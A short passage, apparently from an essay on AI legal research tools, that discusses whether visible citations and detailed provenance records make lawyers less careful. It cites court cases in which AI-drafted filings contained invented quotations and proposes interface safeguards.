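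Visible citations may also make readers less careful, though the evidence is indirect. Taranukhin and Shwartz cite research showing that people and models comparing answers can prefer a longer or better-formatted answer over one with equal or better content. They also warn that people representing themselves may treat an AI answer as the best guidance available. Two court cases fit this worry. Farris's lawyer missed the invented quotations in his CoCounsel draft, and Feldman relied on AI review instead of his own reading. Neither case shows that a citation or a reassuring label caused the carelessness, because nobody knows how carefully either man would have read without one.

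A detailed record could make this problem worse, since eight completed fields look more finished than a bare citation. The tool can show the copied passage next to the claim so that the reader doesn't have to follow a link. It can also visibly distinguish a label proposed by a model from one that a person has confirmed. Software can log that the lawyer opened page 212, but not that the lawyer read it, so the last field depends on the honesty of whoever signs it.
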